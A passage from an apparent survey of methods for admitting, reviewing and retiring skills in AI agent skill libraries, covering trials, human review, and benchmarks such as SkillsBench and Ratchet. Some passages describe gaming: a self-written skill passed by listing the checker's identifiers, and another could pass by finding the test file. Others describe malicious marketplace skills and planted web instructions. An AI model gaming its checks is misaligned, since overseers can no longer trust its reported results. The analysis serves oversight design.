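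The next test is much harder to pass. SkillCommit looks for patches with similar descriptions and runs each one on the others' tasks. A model also judges whether the patches rely on the same procedure, since two patches can sound alike and give conflicting advice. If they seem compatible, a model writes one general skill to replace them, and the agent must complete every original task with it. If success on each task were a coin flip, a useless skill covering six tasks would pass only 1.6% of the time.

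In one case, the general skill was meant to cover seven tasks, and three versions of it passed five, six and four of them. SkillCommit narrowed the second version to the six tasks it had passed, retested it on those six, and added it as a separate skill. The older skill it was meant to replace stayed in the library.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash writing and using the skills, SkillCommit averaged 87.8% on six sets of reasoning tasks, compared with 68.2% without skills and 73.7% for the best rival method. The results on airline rules show why it is worth protecting performance on tasks the agent already completes. SkillCommit and ExpeL, a method that stores lessons from earlier runs, each corrected 24 of the agent's errors, but ExpeL also caused eight new ones while SkillCommit caused none. As a result, SkillCommit scored 96% and ExpeL scored 88%.

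The final test on all the original tasks seems to matter. When He and Yang removed it but still let the model write general skills, the agent answered 22 of the 45 NBA questions correctly, down from 32. They don't report how much results vary between runs, so part of that gap could be due to chance. The test also covers only tasks the system has seen, and a skill's description may be broader than those tasks support.

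### Tests written by a second model

A system may have no ready-made tests for the tasks its skills are meant for. *CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model session to write them. The first session writes a skill and uses it to attempt a task. The second sees the instructions, the input files and the output, but not the skill or the first session's reasoning, so it is less likely to repeat the first session's mistakes. It writes tests for the output and explains any failures, and the first session then revises the skill.

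Once the skill passes these tests, CoEvoSkills uses it to attempt the task again in a fresh environment and applies the benchmark's real tests. The two sessions receive only a pass or fail result. If the attempt failed, the second session writes harder tests and the cycle continues, for up to five rounds of real tests. The second session's tests help show what went wrong between these rounds, but the method still depends on the benchmark's tests for a reliable score.

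Averaged over five runs, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 71.1% of 85 SkillsBench tasks with skills from CoEvoSkills, 53.5% with human-written skills and 30.6% without any. But CoEvoSkills developed each skill on the same task it was later tested on, using up to five results from the real tests, while the people who wrote skills had no such feedback in this comparison. The experiment shows that the method can write a good procedure for a known task, but not that a skill will help on a new one, which is what an admission test for a growing library has to measure.

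Skills written by Claude Opus 4.6 also raised the scores of six other models by 35 to 44 points, although these models too were attempting the same tasks. A separate system with a similar name, EvoSkill, uses correct answers to diagnose failures and chooses skills by their results on held-out tasks.

### Giving credit to the skill or to the agent

A task can succeed despite a bad skill, and as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, the result of a whole run can't establish which skill caused it. A trial addresses this by rerunning the task without the skill. *SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to address it by analysing the original run.

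In SkillsVote, a model divides each run into subtasks, each with one objective, one main source of evidence about the result, and at most one skill. It then judges whether the result came from the skill, the agent's own exploration, the environment or a misleading result signal. The library can change only when a subtask succeeds and the agent has discovered something reusable. SkillsVote keeps failures only for diagnosis, unlike ALIGNEVOSKILL, which learns only from failures.

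Suppose an agent with the read-first skill also discovers that the search tool rejects long queries. It shortens its query, opens a document and answers correctly. SkillsVote could add the query limit to the library as something the agent discovered, without counting the correct answer as a success for the read-first skill. If the search tool had been offline, SkillsVote could attribute the failure to the environment and leave the skill unchanged.

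SkillsVote started with an empty library and added skills during the test. It raised three models' scores by 2.6, 1.1 and 0.9 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and by 2.7, 2.6 and 1.2 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of repairs to real software projects. The gains are small, but if SkillsVote had no effect and the six results were independent, all six would be positive only about once in 64 times. A simpler method that turned finished runs into skills without assigning credit changed the three Terminal-Bench scores by +2.6, −4.1 and −1.0 points.

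The overall scores also hide some losses. With GPT-5.2 on Terminal-Bench, SkillsVote gained 8.0 points on tasks of medium difficulty and lost 6.7 on hard ones. There were only 30 hard tasks, so the loss may be due to chance, but an admission rule based on the overall average wouldn't detect such a loss even if it were real.

In SkillsVote, a model assigns credit by reading a run, so its judgments can be wrong in the same ways as a teacher's review. The system never checks them by repeating the subtask without the skill. They would be more useful for choosing which candidates to test than for replacing the test.

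### The cost of trials

A trial can be cheaper than a teacher's review when task attempts are short and the student is cheap. In three of Liu and Wu's main runs, the student cost an average of $0.27 per run. That covered all the teaching and trials, plus 480 task attempts in the final tests and the tests after earlier rounds, so the average attempt cost less than 0.06 cents. At that rate, a trial with two attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost less than 12 cents. HASP's teacher cost about $1.30 per skill, including its analysis of failures, but it was an older and more expensive model.

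For coding agents, time can be a bigger obstacle than price. Zhang and colleagues allowed up to two hours for each attempt at a SkillsBench task. If an attempt takes ten minutes, a 100-task trial takes about 33 hours of agent time for one candidate. Running attempts in parallel shortens the wait without lowering the cost. It therefore makes sense to filter out broken code with an executable check and obvious mistakes with a teacher's review before running the large trial on the remaining candidates.

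He and Yang report how many tokens each method used to build a library for the NBA questions. SkillCommit used 7.7 million, compared with 5.0 million for ExpeL and 2.2 million for Trace2Skill, which merges lessons from earlier runs into one document. A fourth method, ACE, used 14.5 million without replaying each change as SkillCommit does, so a system that tests repeatedly doesn't necessarily use the most tokens. Reusing stored results reduced the tokens used in SkillCommit's later replays by 31%.

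### When there is no reliable score

A trial is only as good as the score it uses. Trials suit search questions with short answers and programming problems with tests better than research summaries or advice, which have no single correct answer to compare against. SkillsVote records whether a result has objective feedback, depends on a person's preference or has no clear signal, so that it doesn't treat an agent's claim of success as proof. He and Yang acknowledge that their results all come from tasks with known answers and don't show that SkillCommit would work on tasks without known answers.

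A model can score open-ended work, but its biases will affect the trial's results. Even an objective test can reward the wrong thing. For example, the spreadsheet skill from SKILLFLOW might do very well in a trial just because it looks for the file with the tests.

Some tasks also can't be run twice under the same conditions. Sending an email or placing an order has real effects on the first attempt, so a trial needs a simulated copy of the service. A live web page may change between the two runs being compared, so a designer should do them close together and in random order. A person has to judge the skill when no simulation is good enough and no test captures what the user wants.

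## Human authors and reviewers

People can protect a skill library by writing the skills themselves or by reviewing the skills a model writes. *SkillsBench*, the benchmark of tasks with matching expert skills, compares human authors with model authors. It does not test whether a person's approval improves a model's skills.

### Expert skills and self-written skills

The first edition of *SkillsBench*, from February 2026, tested agents on 84 tasks in 11 fields under three conditions: with no skills, with a folder of skills curated by people, or with an instruction to write down useful procedures before starting. Seven combinations of model and agent software attempted each task five times, and an automatic checker passed or failed each attempt.

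Curated skills raised the average pass rate by 16.2 points, from 24.3% to 40.6% (both rounded). In healthcare it rose from 34.2% to 86.1%, and in manufacturing from 1.0% to 42.9%. In software engineering it rose only from 34.4% to 38.9%, probably because models see far more code in training than material such as procedures for reconciling clinical records. Curated skills lowered the pass rate on 16 of the 84 tasks.

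The researchers tested self-written skills on five of the seven combinations and found that they lowered the average by 1.3 points. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.4 points, but GPT-5.2 lost 5.6. The abstract describes this result as no benefit on average, while Jiang and colleagues cite the 1.3-point drop.

The current edition of *SkillsBench* has 87 tasks and 18 combinations. Curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain similar to the earlier edition's, but they lowered the pass rate on 13 tasks. Self-written skills did much worse than in the earlier edition. On the three combinations tested, they lowered the pass rate by 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 points compared with no skills.

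The two editions used different models and different procedures for writing the skills, so the larger loss doesn't mean that models have become worse at writing them. The tasks changed too. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), which uses the 87-task release, counts only 79 tasks in common with an earlier set of 86, and some of those 79 have new instructions, skills or environments.

The gain from curated skills is also larger than a typical human-written skill would produce. The benchmark's maintainers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and chose skills from the top quarter of a quality scale. These skills averaged 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. The self-written skills went through no such selection.

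### Why the self-written skills failed

In the current edition, one session of the agent reads the task and writes a skill, but is instructed not to solve the task. A fresh session then attempts the task with that skill. The researchers read a few runs, most of which they chose because the conditions gave very different results.

In 10 of 12 such runs by the coding agents Codex and Gemini CLI, the second session never opened or mentioned the skill. This makes the 11-point losses hard to explain, because a skill can't mislead an agent that hasn't read it. Codex has no result for 3 of its 261 runs and Gemini CLI has none for 8, which may explain at most 1.1 and 3.1 points of the losses if missing results count as failures. The rest may have little to do with the skills' content.

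With Claude Code, the two sessions shared a single run, and on one task writing the skill used up the run before the second session had produced anything. The first session had already made a correct file but left it in a temporary folder because it had been told only to write a skill.

Some skills did contain serious errors. The self-written skill for calculating the mass of a scanned object contained a warning that the coordinates were in millimetres and a script that converted them. In both attempts, the agent ran the script without question and got a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The expert skill for the same task includes an instruction not to assume millimetres. The example is not clear-cut, though, because ten days after these runs the checker was changed to also accept the millimetre reading.

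The self-written skill that succeeded most clearly did so by a kind of cheating. The task was to repair a web page that shifts as it loads, and the skill listed the faulty components and every identifier that the checker looks for. The agent passed every time with this skill and never with the expert skill, which gives only general guidance and measuring tools. A trial on the original task would have given the self-written skill a perfect score, but a reviewer who knew that it was meant for other web pages too should have rejected it.

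A HackerNoon writer who says he gets great value from agent-written skills objects that the first edition of *SkillsBench* asked models to write skills for tasks they had not yet attempted. He compares this to asking a model to think before answering. After an agent has struggled with a task, it can record the steps that caused trouble, which is what a skill should contain. The objection also applies to the current edition. HASP, SkillMaster and most of the other systems described so far write skills from finished runs, so the poor results in *SkillsBench* are weak evidence about them.

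### What practice adds

Model-written skills do far better when the system can try them out and revise them. *SkillEvolver* (2026) describes a method that writes a skill from a set of training tasks, then refines it. The first version passed 48.2% of *SkillsBench* attempts and the refined version 56.9%, compared with 43.6% for the curated skills. A version of Anthropic's skill for writing skills reached only 33.9% with the same training tasks, so access to them was not enough by itself. *Skill∞* (2026) also reports that automatically optimised skills beat curated ones, by a smaller margin.

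The table gives pass rates from these experiments. The *SkillsBench* rows average only the combinations on which the researchers tested self-written skills.

| Experiment | No skills | Curated by people | Self-written, unrefined | Model-written, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SkillsBench*, first edition | 22.3% | 38.8% | 21.0% | – |
| *SkillsBench*, current edition | 41.9% | 62.8% | 31.6% | – |
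| *SkillEvolver* | 29.9% | 43.6% | 32.0% | 56.9% |
| *Skill∞* | 45.5% | 56.4% | 42.9% | 60.7% |

The unrefined figure in the SkillEvolver row comes from the first edition of *SkillsBench*, so it isn't an independent result.

It is uncertain how far practice puts a model ahead of the experts. SkillEvolver beat the curated skills by 13.3 points in its own paper, but in *Skill∞*'s comparison it scored 54.5%, 1.9 points below them. The agents' scores without skills also differed widely between the two papers, and *FinSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark for investment tasks, warns that the measured gain from a skill depends on how well the agent already does on that test. The experts were also at a disadvantage because they wrote their skills independently of the benchmark, while SkillEvolver had training tasks to practise on.

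*Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) tested agents on financial work, scoring them 5,280 times in each condition on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.366 without skills, 0.528 with skills curated by experts and 0.371 with self-written ones. The 0.005 gain from self-written skills could be chance. Curated skills added 0.278 on building portfolios, where they supplied validated solvers, but only 0.054 on analysing companies. Much of the experts' advantage here seems to come from working code, which a model could also produce by testing its own scripts. *FinSkillBench* makes a similar point about its own curated skills, which combine formulas, scripts, correct argument names and warnings about common mistakes.

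### What careful human review looks like

None of these experiments has people review model-written skills. A direct test would have people approve, correct or reject each skill, then compare the reviewed and unreviewed libraries on held-out tasks. If the reviewers also saw trial results, comparing their library with a third, whose skills were admitted on those results alone, would show what the reviewers added.

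The nearest thing to evidence is the process that admitted tasks and skills to *SkillsBench*, although people had submitted them. Each submission first had to pass four automatic checks, one of which looked for answers hidden in the skills. At least one maintainer then reviewed it for 30 minutes or more. In the first edition, the maintainers had five questions to answer:

- Is the data realistic?
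- Would a professional do this task?
- Does the reference solution match how an expert would work?
- Are the skills correct, consistent and useful beyond this task?
- Could an agent cheat?

Reviewers also ran agents with and without the skills and wrote up the failures, so they had measured results to judge from, unlike HASP's teacher. *SkillsBench* reports that 87 of 400 submissions (22%) were accepted for the current edition. This shows that reviewers were willing to reject submissions, but the rate isn't comparable with that of HASP's teacher because a submission could fail for reasons unrelated to its skills.

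They still missed some problems, including the checker for the scanned object and possibly the skills that lowered results on 13 tasks. Each task had 54 runs per condition, so the largest drop, 7.4 points, amounts to four runs, and each 1.9-point drop amounts to one. Few of the 13 drops are strong evidence that a harmful skill got through.

### How agents handle the skills they write

Agents in everyday use can add skills with much less scrutiny. Nigam and Saboo (2026), in *Developer’s Guide to Building ADK Agents with Skills*, describe a "skill factory" for Google's Agent Development Kit, a set of tools for building agents. The factory is itself a skill, with instructions for writing a SKILL.md file, the format's specification and a worked example. In the guide's demonstration, a user asks for a skill to review Python code for security faults, and the agent reads the specification and the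 example, then writes the skill.

The guide describes two ways for a new skill to enter the library. In the first, the factory's instructions tell the agent to print the whole file for the user to save, so saving it is a form of approval. In the second, the agent can write and load new skills while it runs, "without human intervention". The guide recommends that a person review the final SKILL.md and that developers test the skill before deployment. These are only recommendations, so a developer who wants to require approval has to build that step.

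Approval should cover changes to existing skills as well as new skills, because someone who approved the original has not approved later rewrites. This is especially important when edits are untested, as they are by default in Hermes Agent.

The final file also gives reviewers little to base a decision on. It shows what the agent will read, but not which failure prompted the skill, what the old version contained or how the agent performs with the skill. For example, the file for the self-written skill about the scanned object shows a confidently worded warning about millimetres. Reviewers would have a reason to check the units if they also saw that the answer was off by a factor of a thousand.

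Because skills are files, a developer can keep every version and restore an old one if a change goes wrong. Restoring the file doesn't undo what the agent did while the bad version was active, such as sending an email, and it doesn't change copies of the skill elsewhere. Nigam and Saboo say that more than 40 products can load the same format, so someone may approve a skill for an agent that can only read files, and a colleague may later install it in an agent that can also delete them.

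### What a person can judge

A person's main advantage over a teacher model is knowing the place where the agent works. Suppose a support agent learns that it closes more cases when it offers a refund immediately, and writes a skill to do so. The code runs, a teacher model finds the text clear, and a trial shows more closed cases. A manager would still reject the skill, because the company requires a second signature for refunds above $100. A teacher model given that rule in writing could have caught the problem too, but many local rules exist only in people's heads or in documents the agent can't access.

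Approving permissions depends more on authority than on knowledge. A teacher can recognise that a skill sends customer records to an outside service, but someone responsible for those records has to decide whether the company accepts that.

The person who asked for a skill also knows what it is for. If they have fifty web pages to repair, a skill that fixes only one of them perfectly is useless, though it would be fine if that were the only page.

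Where a skill came from matters for safety. Jiang and colleagues describe an attack called ClawHavoc, in which nearly 1,200 malicious skills entered a major marketplace for agents and stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. An agent that writes its own skills avoids that route, but if it searches the web, an instruction planted in a page could still end up in a skill. A reviewer who can see which pages the agent read is more likely to notice this. However, reading a skill is a weak defence on its own when the script is long, and people may be no better than GPT-5.4 at telling which of two sensible skills will help.

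### Approving every skill or only some

A typical skill takes a few minutes to read. In a collection of about 767,000 public skills, *SkillsBench* found a median SKILL.md of roughly 1,200 tokens, and 60% of the packages contained nothing else. Reviewing a skill properly, with test runs, takes much longer. At 30 minutes each, reviewing HASP's 85 skills would take more than 42 hours. At $50 an hour, that is $25 per skill, about 19 times what the teacher cost. At the same pace, one person would need about 500 working years to review the roughly two million public skills that *SkillsBench* counted. On the busiest day in April 2026, people and agents published 33,692 new ones.

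The best argument for having a person approve every skill is that harm is hard to predict from how a skill looks. A line of plain text can make an agent skip a backup. A small skill may also affect thousands of later tasks before anyone notices. Any rule that exempts minor skills needs a way to decide which skills are minor, and if a model decides, people won't review the skills it wrongly labels as minor.

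A person who has approved forty harmless skills in a row is likely to read the next one less carefully. A dangerous skill then gets the same two minutes as a trivial one, and approval gives false assurance. Waiting for approval also delays useful skills, which matters when an agent proposes several a day.

For a small library, such as a team's twenty skills for its own code, having people approve every skill takes little time and is probably worth it. For one that grows by dozens of skills a week, it makes more sense for people to review only the skills that can do lasting damage: those that spend money, delete or publish something, send messages, or use passwords and private data. The software should enforce this boundary so that no model has to judge it. For example, an unapproved skill that runs in an environment without messaging access can't send a message, even if a reviewer overlooks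 that risk. When a skill is written advice, the limit has to apply to the whole agent while the advice is in its context, because the text has no permissions of its own.

The remaining skills can enter after passing an executable check and a task trial, with a person reviewing a random sample. The reviewer uses the sample to estimate how often these automatic checks admit a skill that a person would have rejected. Suppose 8 of 80 new skills are high-impact and the reviewer also samples 8 of the rest. At half an hour per skill, reviewing these 16 takes 8 hours, compared with 40 hours for all 80. If two of the eight sampled skills are bad, the designer should return to having every new skill reviewed until the automatic checks improve.

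## Maintaining the library after admission

An admission gate tests a skill against the tasks, tools and other skills that exist at the time, and any of these can change. The read-first skill might pass a fair trial and then lose its value if users start asking questions that search snippets already answer, or if the library gains a skill that opens and compares two sources. If the search provider then replaces READ, the skill will do harm, even though admitting it was correct.

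A change of model can have the same effect. *Before the Next Rollout* (2026) compares an agent's success with a skill to its success with a version that lacks the task-specific guidance. This difference changes when the model is trained further, even though the skill's text stays the same. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), which covers agents that act in the physical world, gives the example of ASPIRE, whose verifier checks each library entry only at admission. ASPIRE's designers warn that entries may become stale, redundant or misleading as the library grows.

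### Recording what each skill does

A designer needs a log of each skill's use to know which skills to repair or remove. *OpenKAGE* (2026) describes a group of agents that write skills as code and share them. For each skill, the system counts successes and failures separately for the current version and across all versions. It also records the number of revisions and up to ten different error samples.

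A skill's lifetime record and its record since the last revision are both useful. If a skill failed 40 times before a repair and has succeeded five times since, its lifetime record of 5 successes in 45 runs hides the fact that the repair worked. But if the agent revises a skill every week, the record since the last revision is always short, and only the lifetime record shows that no version has worked for long.

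When several skills are active in one run, the log also has to record which one caused the result. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) note in *SkillAdaptor* that existing methods usually update skills based on whole runs. If a failed search uses five skills and the log counts a failure against each, one bad skill may worsen the records of four good ones.

HASP keeps a more detailed record of each intervention: the agent's state, the proposed action, the corrected action, any added note, the skills that fired and what happened next. It then scores the intervention on timing, type, correctness and outcome, and subtracts points if a skill fired on a step that needed no correction. Liu and colleagues use these scores to choose training examples. A designer could also use them to find skills that keep replacing good actions.

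### Retirement by results

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Library Drift*, describe Ratchet, a system in which Claude Opus 4.7 writes, selects and retires short text skills for programming problems. Ratchet uses at most one skill per problem, so it can connect each result to a single skill. It scores each skill with a simple formula:

score = (successes − failures) / uses

Ratchet retires a skill once it has at least 100 uses and a score of −0.10 or lower (a success rate of 45% or lower).

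This formula does not compare results with the skill to results without it. Suppose the model solves 25% of a group of hard problems without a skill and 40% with it. After 100 uses, the skill's score is (40 − 60) / 100, or −0.20, so Ratchet retires it even though it raises success by 15 percentage points. On easy problems, a skill that lowers success from 90% to 70% scores +0.40 and stays. The longer version of *Ratchet* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that retirement is based on correlation, not causation.

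One remedy is to withhold each skill at random from some of the real tasks it matches, perhaps one in ten. Comparing those tasks with the rest estimates the skill's effect under current conditions. But at that rate, it takes about 1,000 matching tasks to get 100 without the skill, and the agent loses any benefit the skill would have had on those 100.

Retirement also depends on a reliable measure of success. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that systems that revise and retire their own skills assume such a measure already exists. If a model judge accepts every correct answer and half of the wrong ones, a skill with a true success rate of 30% will appear to succeed 65% of the time. Ratchet's formula would then give +0.30 instead of −0.40. Collecting more samples can't remove this kind of bias, as *When the World Is the Test Suite* explains.

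### The Library Drift experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested Ratchet on MBPP+, a benchmark of short Python programming problems. They ran Claude Opus 4.7 five times on each of 378 problems, discarded the roughly 273 it solved every time, and drew 100 at random from the rest. They had Ratchet learn from 60 of these and tested it on the other 40. The model answered each problem in a single call and couldn't run its code.

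Each run had 100 rounds, and each round had five steps:

1. Ratchet attempts the 40 test problems with its current skills and records the score.
2. It attempts the 60 training problems in the same way.
3. The model, acting as a critic, reads each failed training attempt. It labels the type of failure and judges whether the skill helped, hurt, made no difference or did not apply.
4. Ratchet groups similar failures from the last six rounds. If a group has at least three, the model can write a skill for it, with a limit of two new skills per round.
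5. Ratchet recalculates every skill's score and retires those with poor records. If a new skill would take the library above 50 active skills, it removes the lowest-scoring one.

Ratchet admits a new skill after checking its format, its length and its similarity to existing skills. No teacher scores the skill and no task trial tests it, so Ratchet depends almost entirely on what happens after admission. Ratchet also gives the model a fixed guide to writing skills for this benchmark. The guide requires each skill to name mistakes seen in the runs and a concrete check to make before returning the answer. It forbids vague advice and skills that cover several patterns.

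Averaged over three runs, pass@1 rose from 0.258 in the first round, before there were any skills, to 0.584 over the last ten rounds, or from about 10 problems out of 40 to about 23. The researchers then changed one part of the system at a time. In the table, the gain is the average score in the last ten rounds minus the average in the first ten.

| Version | Gain, in points | Active skills at the end | Test problems given a skill |
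|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +32.8 | 50 | 73% |
| Writes skills but never uses them | +0.2 | 42 | 0% |
| Always uses the top search result | +7.7 | 42 | 98% |
| No writing guide | +18.7 | 50 | 80% |
| Retires skills earlier and more readily | −1.9 | 2 | 19% |
| Does not merge similar failure labels | +37.4 | 50 | 80% |
| Does not skip failures that a skill already covers | +36.3 | 50 | 70% |
| Allows 100 active skills | +31.7 | 100 | 75% |
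| Rewrites the guide every ten rounds | +37.2 | 50 | 74% |

The model's freedom to choose among the skills found by search, or to use none, mattered most. Always using the top search result lowered performance by 25.1 points, while removing the writing guide lowered it by 14.1. Zhang and colleagues call the guide the single most valuable component, but their figures suggest that using a skill on the wrong problem did more harm than removing the guide.

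Removing either of two steps that Ratchet uses against duplicate skills did no harm, and the researchers conclude that the writing guide makes such steps unnecessary for a library of this size. The evidence is limited because they never removed both steps together, and Ratchet still compared each new skill with the existing ones and showed the model the current library with an instruction not to duplicate it.

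The version with harsher retirement ended with two skills and scored 1.9 points below where it started. That loss is less than one problem out of 40, although all three runs declined. Zhang and colleagues blame unlucky early results, since this version could retire a skill after 20 uses instead of 100. But they also raised the threshold from −0.10 to 0, so the system retired any skill that failed on at least half of its problems. Without skills, the model failed about three-quarters of the problems. A skill that raised success from 25% to 40% would have an 87% chance of being retired at its 20th use, and more uses would make its removal more certain. The threshold may therefore have done more harm than the small number of uses.

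Every version in the experiment had a cap and a retirement rule, so none tested a library that grows without limits. Doubling the cap gave almost the same average gain, though the three runs varied more, from 17.2 to 44.0 points. The version that gained 0.2 points wrote and retired skills as usual but never used them, so it doesn't show the effect of neglecting a library either. The results are good evidence that a model can build a very useful library with almost no admission gate, but they don't show that retirement or the cap caused the gain, or that the library would have declined without them.

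Zhang and colleagues use "library drift" more narrowly than the decline discussed so far, only for cases where the agent does worse than it would with no skills. The no-skill score here was about 26%, so a fall from 58% to 40% wouldn't count. They also give a proof that Ratchet's score can't fall more than a fixed margin below the no-skill score. With the standard settings that margin is 35 points, so a score of zero would still be within it. The proof also assumes that the retirement score estimates a skill's effect compared with using no skill, but the formula above doesn't estimate that.

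The 40 test problems could influence Ratchet's library. Ratchet wrote skills only from the training failures, but its retirement scores appear to include results on the test problems, and it could restore an earlier version of the library based on the test score. This influence probably explains little of the 32.8-point gain, but a fresh set of problems would have given a cleaner result.

*Ratchet* reports the same MBPP+ experiment and figures as *Library Drift*, which it describes as its earlier workshop version, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. *Ratchet* adds a trial on 150 difficult problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software, with Claude Code as the agent. On the 60 test problems, the success rate rose from 65% in the first round to a peak of 87% within 20 rounds. Picking the best of 20 rounds exaggerates the gain, because chance alone could produce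 a peak up to about 11 points above the true average. On MBPP+, even the version that never used its skills peaked 9 points above its first round.

### Skills that are rarely needed

A skill for restoring a database from a backup might run only twice a year. If it saves the data both times, it is worth more than a formatting skill that saves a minute every day, but a log of recent use can make it look worthless. Ratchet avoids retiring such a skill on a short record by requiring at least 100 uses first. The cap is more dangerous because it removes whichever skill has the lowest score. A skill used once, on a task that failed for an unrelated reason, has a score of −1 and would be removed first unless the cap also required a minimum number of uses.

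The log should record how often tasks needed the skill and how often the agent used it. If none of the last 1,000 tasks involved a lost database, a designer can't judge the backup skill's quality from its lack of use. If the agent ignored the skill on ten tasks that needed it, the description probably needs work. A designer can also test rare but important skills with a few practice tasks, such as restoring a test database each month, instead of waiting for an emergency.

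A skill can stay available without taking up much of the context. *OpenKAGE* loads the code of every verified skill so that an agent can call it, but lists only the 20 with the most successes, plus any that a search finds for the current goal. A backup skill then takes up no context until the agent has a matching task. This works for code but not for written advice, which affects the model only when it is in the context. In both cases, the search still has to find the skill.

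A frequently used skill may be a better candidate for retirement than a rarely used one if the model no longer needs it. *Beyond Gain* (2026) warns that comparing results with and without the skill isn't enough to show this. The difference is zero if the model succeeds 95% of the time either way, which means it no longer needs the skill, but also if it succeeds 5% of the time either way, which means it still lacks the ability and the skill needs repair or replacement. *Beyond Gain* therefore bases retirement on how well the model does without the skill, and found no detectable harm from removing skills from SkillsBench this way.

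### Upkeep by fixed rules

Ratchet's critic and skill writer need thousands of model calls, and a standard run took 6.5 hours, compared with 2.3 hours for the version that never used its skills. *SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) instead applies fixed rules to the library between tasks, with almost no calls to a language model.

SkillOps stores five facts about each skill: when it applies, what it does, what it produces, how to check the output, and how it is known to fail. It also links skills that depend on each other, have compatible inputs and outputs, duplicate each other, or reach the same goal in different ways. The maintenance procedure then has four steps:

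1. It scores every skill from 0 to 1 on its utility, its redundancy, its compatibility with other skills, its failure rate, and whether it lacks a check on its output. Utility is the share of recent task calls that used the skill successfully.
2. It combines the scores into a diagnosis of the whole library. If the diagnosis is below a set threshold, it leaves the library alone.
3. It passes risk along the links between skills, so that a sound skill that relies on a faulty one also counts as risky.
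4. It merges duplicates, repairs risky skills, retires those with low utility, and adds missing checks. If one skill's output doesn't fit the next skill's input, it adds a converter between them.

The risk calculation in step 3 is

new risk = (1 − α) × own risk + α × highest risk among the skills it relies on

where α sets how strongly risk spreads. With α at 0.5, a skill with a risk of 0.1 that relies on one with a risk of 0.7 gets a new risk of 0.4. SkillOps can then add a check before a bad output causes trouble further along.

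The rules take little compute because they check simple signs, such as an empty field, a recorded failure or two skills with identical code, but they capture little of what a skill means. The utility rule works especially badly for rarely used skills. If the agent successfully uses the backup skill on 2 of its last 1,000 tasks, that skill's utility is 0.002, while a poor formatting skill that fails on half of its 300 uses scores 0.15.

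In the main test, SkillOps completed 79.5% of household tasks in ALFWorld, 8.8 percentage points more than the best competing method. Maintenance may have had little to do with this gain, because SkillOps also used its own method to choose and combine skills. The libraries in this test contained 200 human-curated skills from SkillsBench, without the damaged copies that Song and colleagues added to larger libraries. The skills are also an odd match for the tasks, since they were written for professional work, not for moving objects around a house.

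Giving the cleaned library to other agents is a better test of the upkeep. Agents that rely on search gained 0.68 to 2.90 points. Song and colleagues found that cleaning made no difference to some other kinds of agent and could conflict with agents that repair skills during a task. A gain of one or two points is still worthwhile if cleaning takes almost no resources and the rules don't delete anything important.

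### Merging, versions and rollback

Merging overlapping skills into one avoids the problems of near-duplicates. Zhao and colleagues found that the strongest libraries usually had one or a few skills that the model revised repeatedly as new kinds of task appeared. But a skill revised to cover every new case can become too large to maintain. *When the World Is the Test Suite* mentions a perception skill that grew to 3,056 lines with 33 thresholds. Ratchet prevents this by limiting each skill to 1,500 characters. Before deleting the original skills, a designer should run the merged skill on tasks that each of them could solve, as SkillCommit does.

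HASP allows at most 50 active skills. When it revises a skill, it keeps the old versions for audit, but only the latest version can fire. Suppose version 1 of the read-first skill always forces a READ, and version 2 makes an exception when a snippet contains the answer. If both could fire, version 1 would override the exception. Keeping the inactive version lets a designer see which rule was in force in an old run, compare the two on the same questions, and restore version 1 if version 2 is worse.

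Revisions often turn out worse. *EvoGuard* (2026) studies agents that rewrite a skill after every task, using only the run they have just finished. Of 1,137 rewrites by an ordinary model, 42.2% scored below the version they were based on, as did 40.0% of 900 rewrites by a model trained specifically to write skills. A system that overwrites the old text loses the better version in each of those cases. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, restoring lost passages repaired much of the damage from repeated rewriting, but this was possible only because the original skills still existed.

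Ratchet can roll back the whole library at once. It records the round with the best test score and marks any later round that scores more than 10 points lower. After five marked rounds in a row, it restores the library from the best round and archives the newer one. Waiting for five rounds prevents one unlucky score from triggering a rollback.

However, the best score may have been due to luck. Without any skills in use, the MBPP+ score usually stayed between 25% and 30%, but it peaked at 37.5%. Compared with that peak, every later round at 25% would count as a decline, even though nothing had changed. Testing the old and new libraries on the same problems before a rollback would avoid this. Restoring the whole library also removes good skills added since the best round, while restoring just one skill can break others that depend on its newer version.

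Rollback usually can't fix a skill that has gone stale, because the older versions tend to rely on the same outdated tool or page.

### Detecting stale assumptions

An agent's success can drop quickly when the software it uses changes. *Experience Rot* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents with stored workflows lost 11 to 14 points when a web interface changed but the tasks did not. In *SkillShift-Bench*, Li (2026) made controlled changes to three web systems and found that agents with learned skills succeeded less often, needed more interactions and had more skill failures. The most damaging changes were those that affected whether a stored action still worked.

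Outdated instructions may do less visible damage when the agent can recover. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Assunção, 2026) examined files that tell coding agents how to work in a software project. It tested agents on 22 repair tasks, with each of three outdated instructions from real projects left as it was, corrected or removed. With the outdated test command, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made roughly two more tool calls per run than with the correct one, an increase of a third. The study detected no difference for the other two instructions. The agents generally got past the immediate failures, but none corrected the file in 732 runs, so the next agent would meet the same problem.

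Most changes in the outside world don't affect a given skill. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillGuard, which checks only the assumptions that a skill needs in order to work, called its environment contract. For example, a skill might install version 1 of a search library and also contain a comment that its author once tested version 1 on a laptop. A new release could break the installation step, but it wouldn't affect the comment.

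SkillGuard works as follows:

1. A program scans the skill for 15 kinds of reference, including web addresses, version numbers, imported packages and configuration settings.
2. A language model turns these into structured records and adds assumptions that the scan can't recognise, such as the expected format of a response. It labels each record as operational, meaning that the skill relies on it, or incidental. Most skills produce between 15 and 40 records.
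3. SkillGuard checks the operational records. If it has a list of known changes, it looks for records that match the old values. Otherwise it consults live sources, such as package registries and the responses of web addresses.
4. For each broken assumption, it gives a model the skill, the exact passage and any known old and new values. The model writes two possible repairs, and SkillGuard takes the first that contains every new value and no longer contains the old one.

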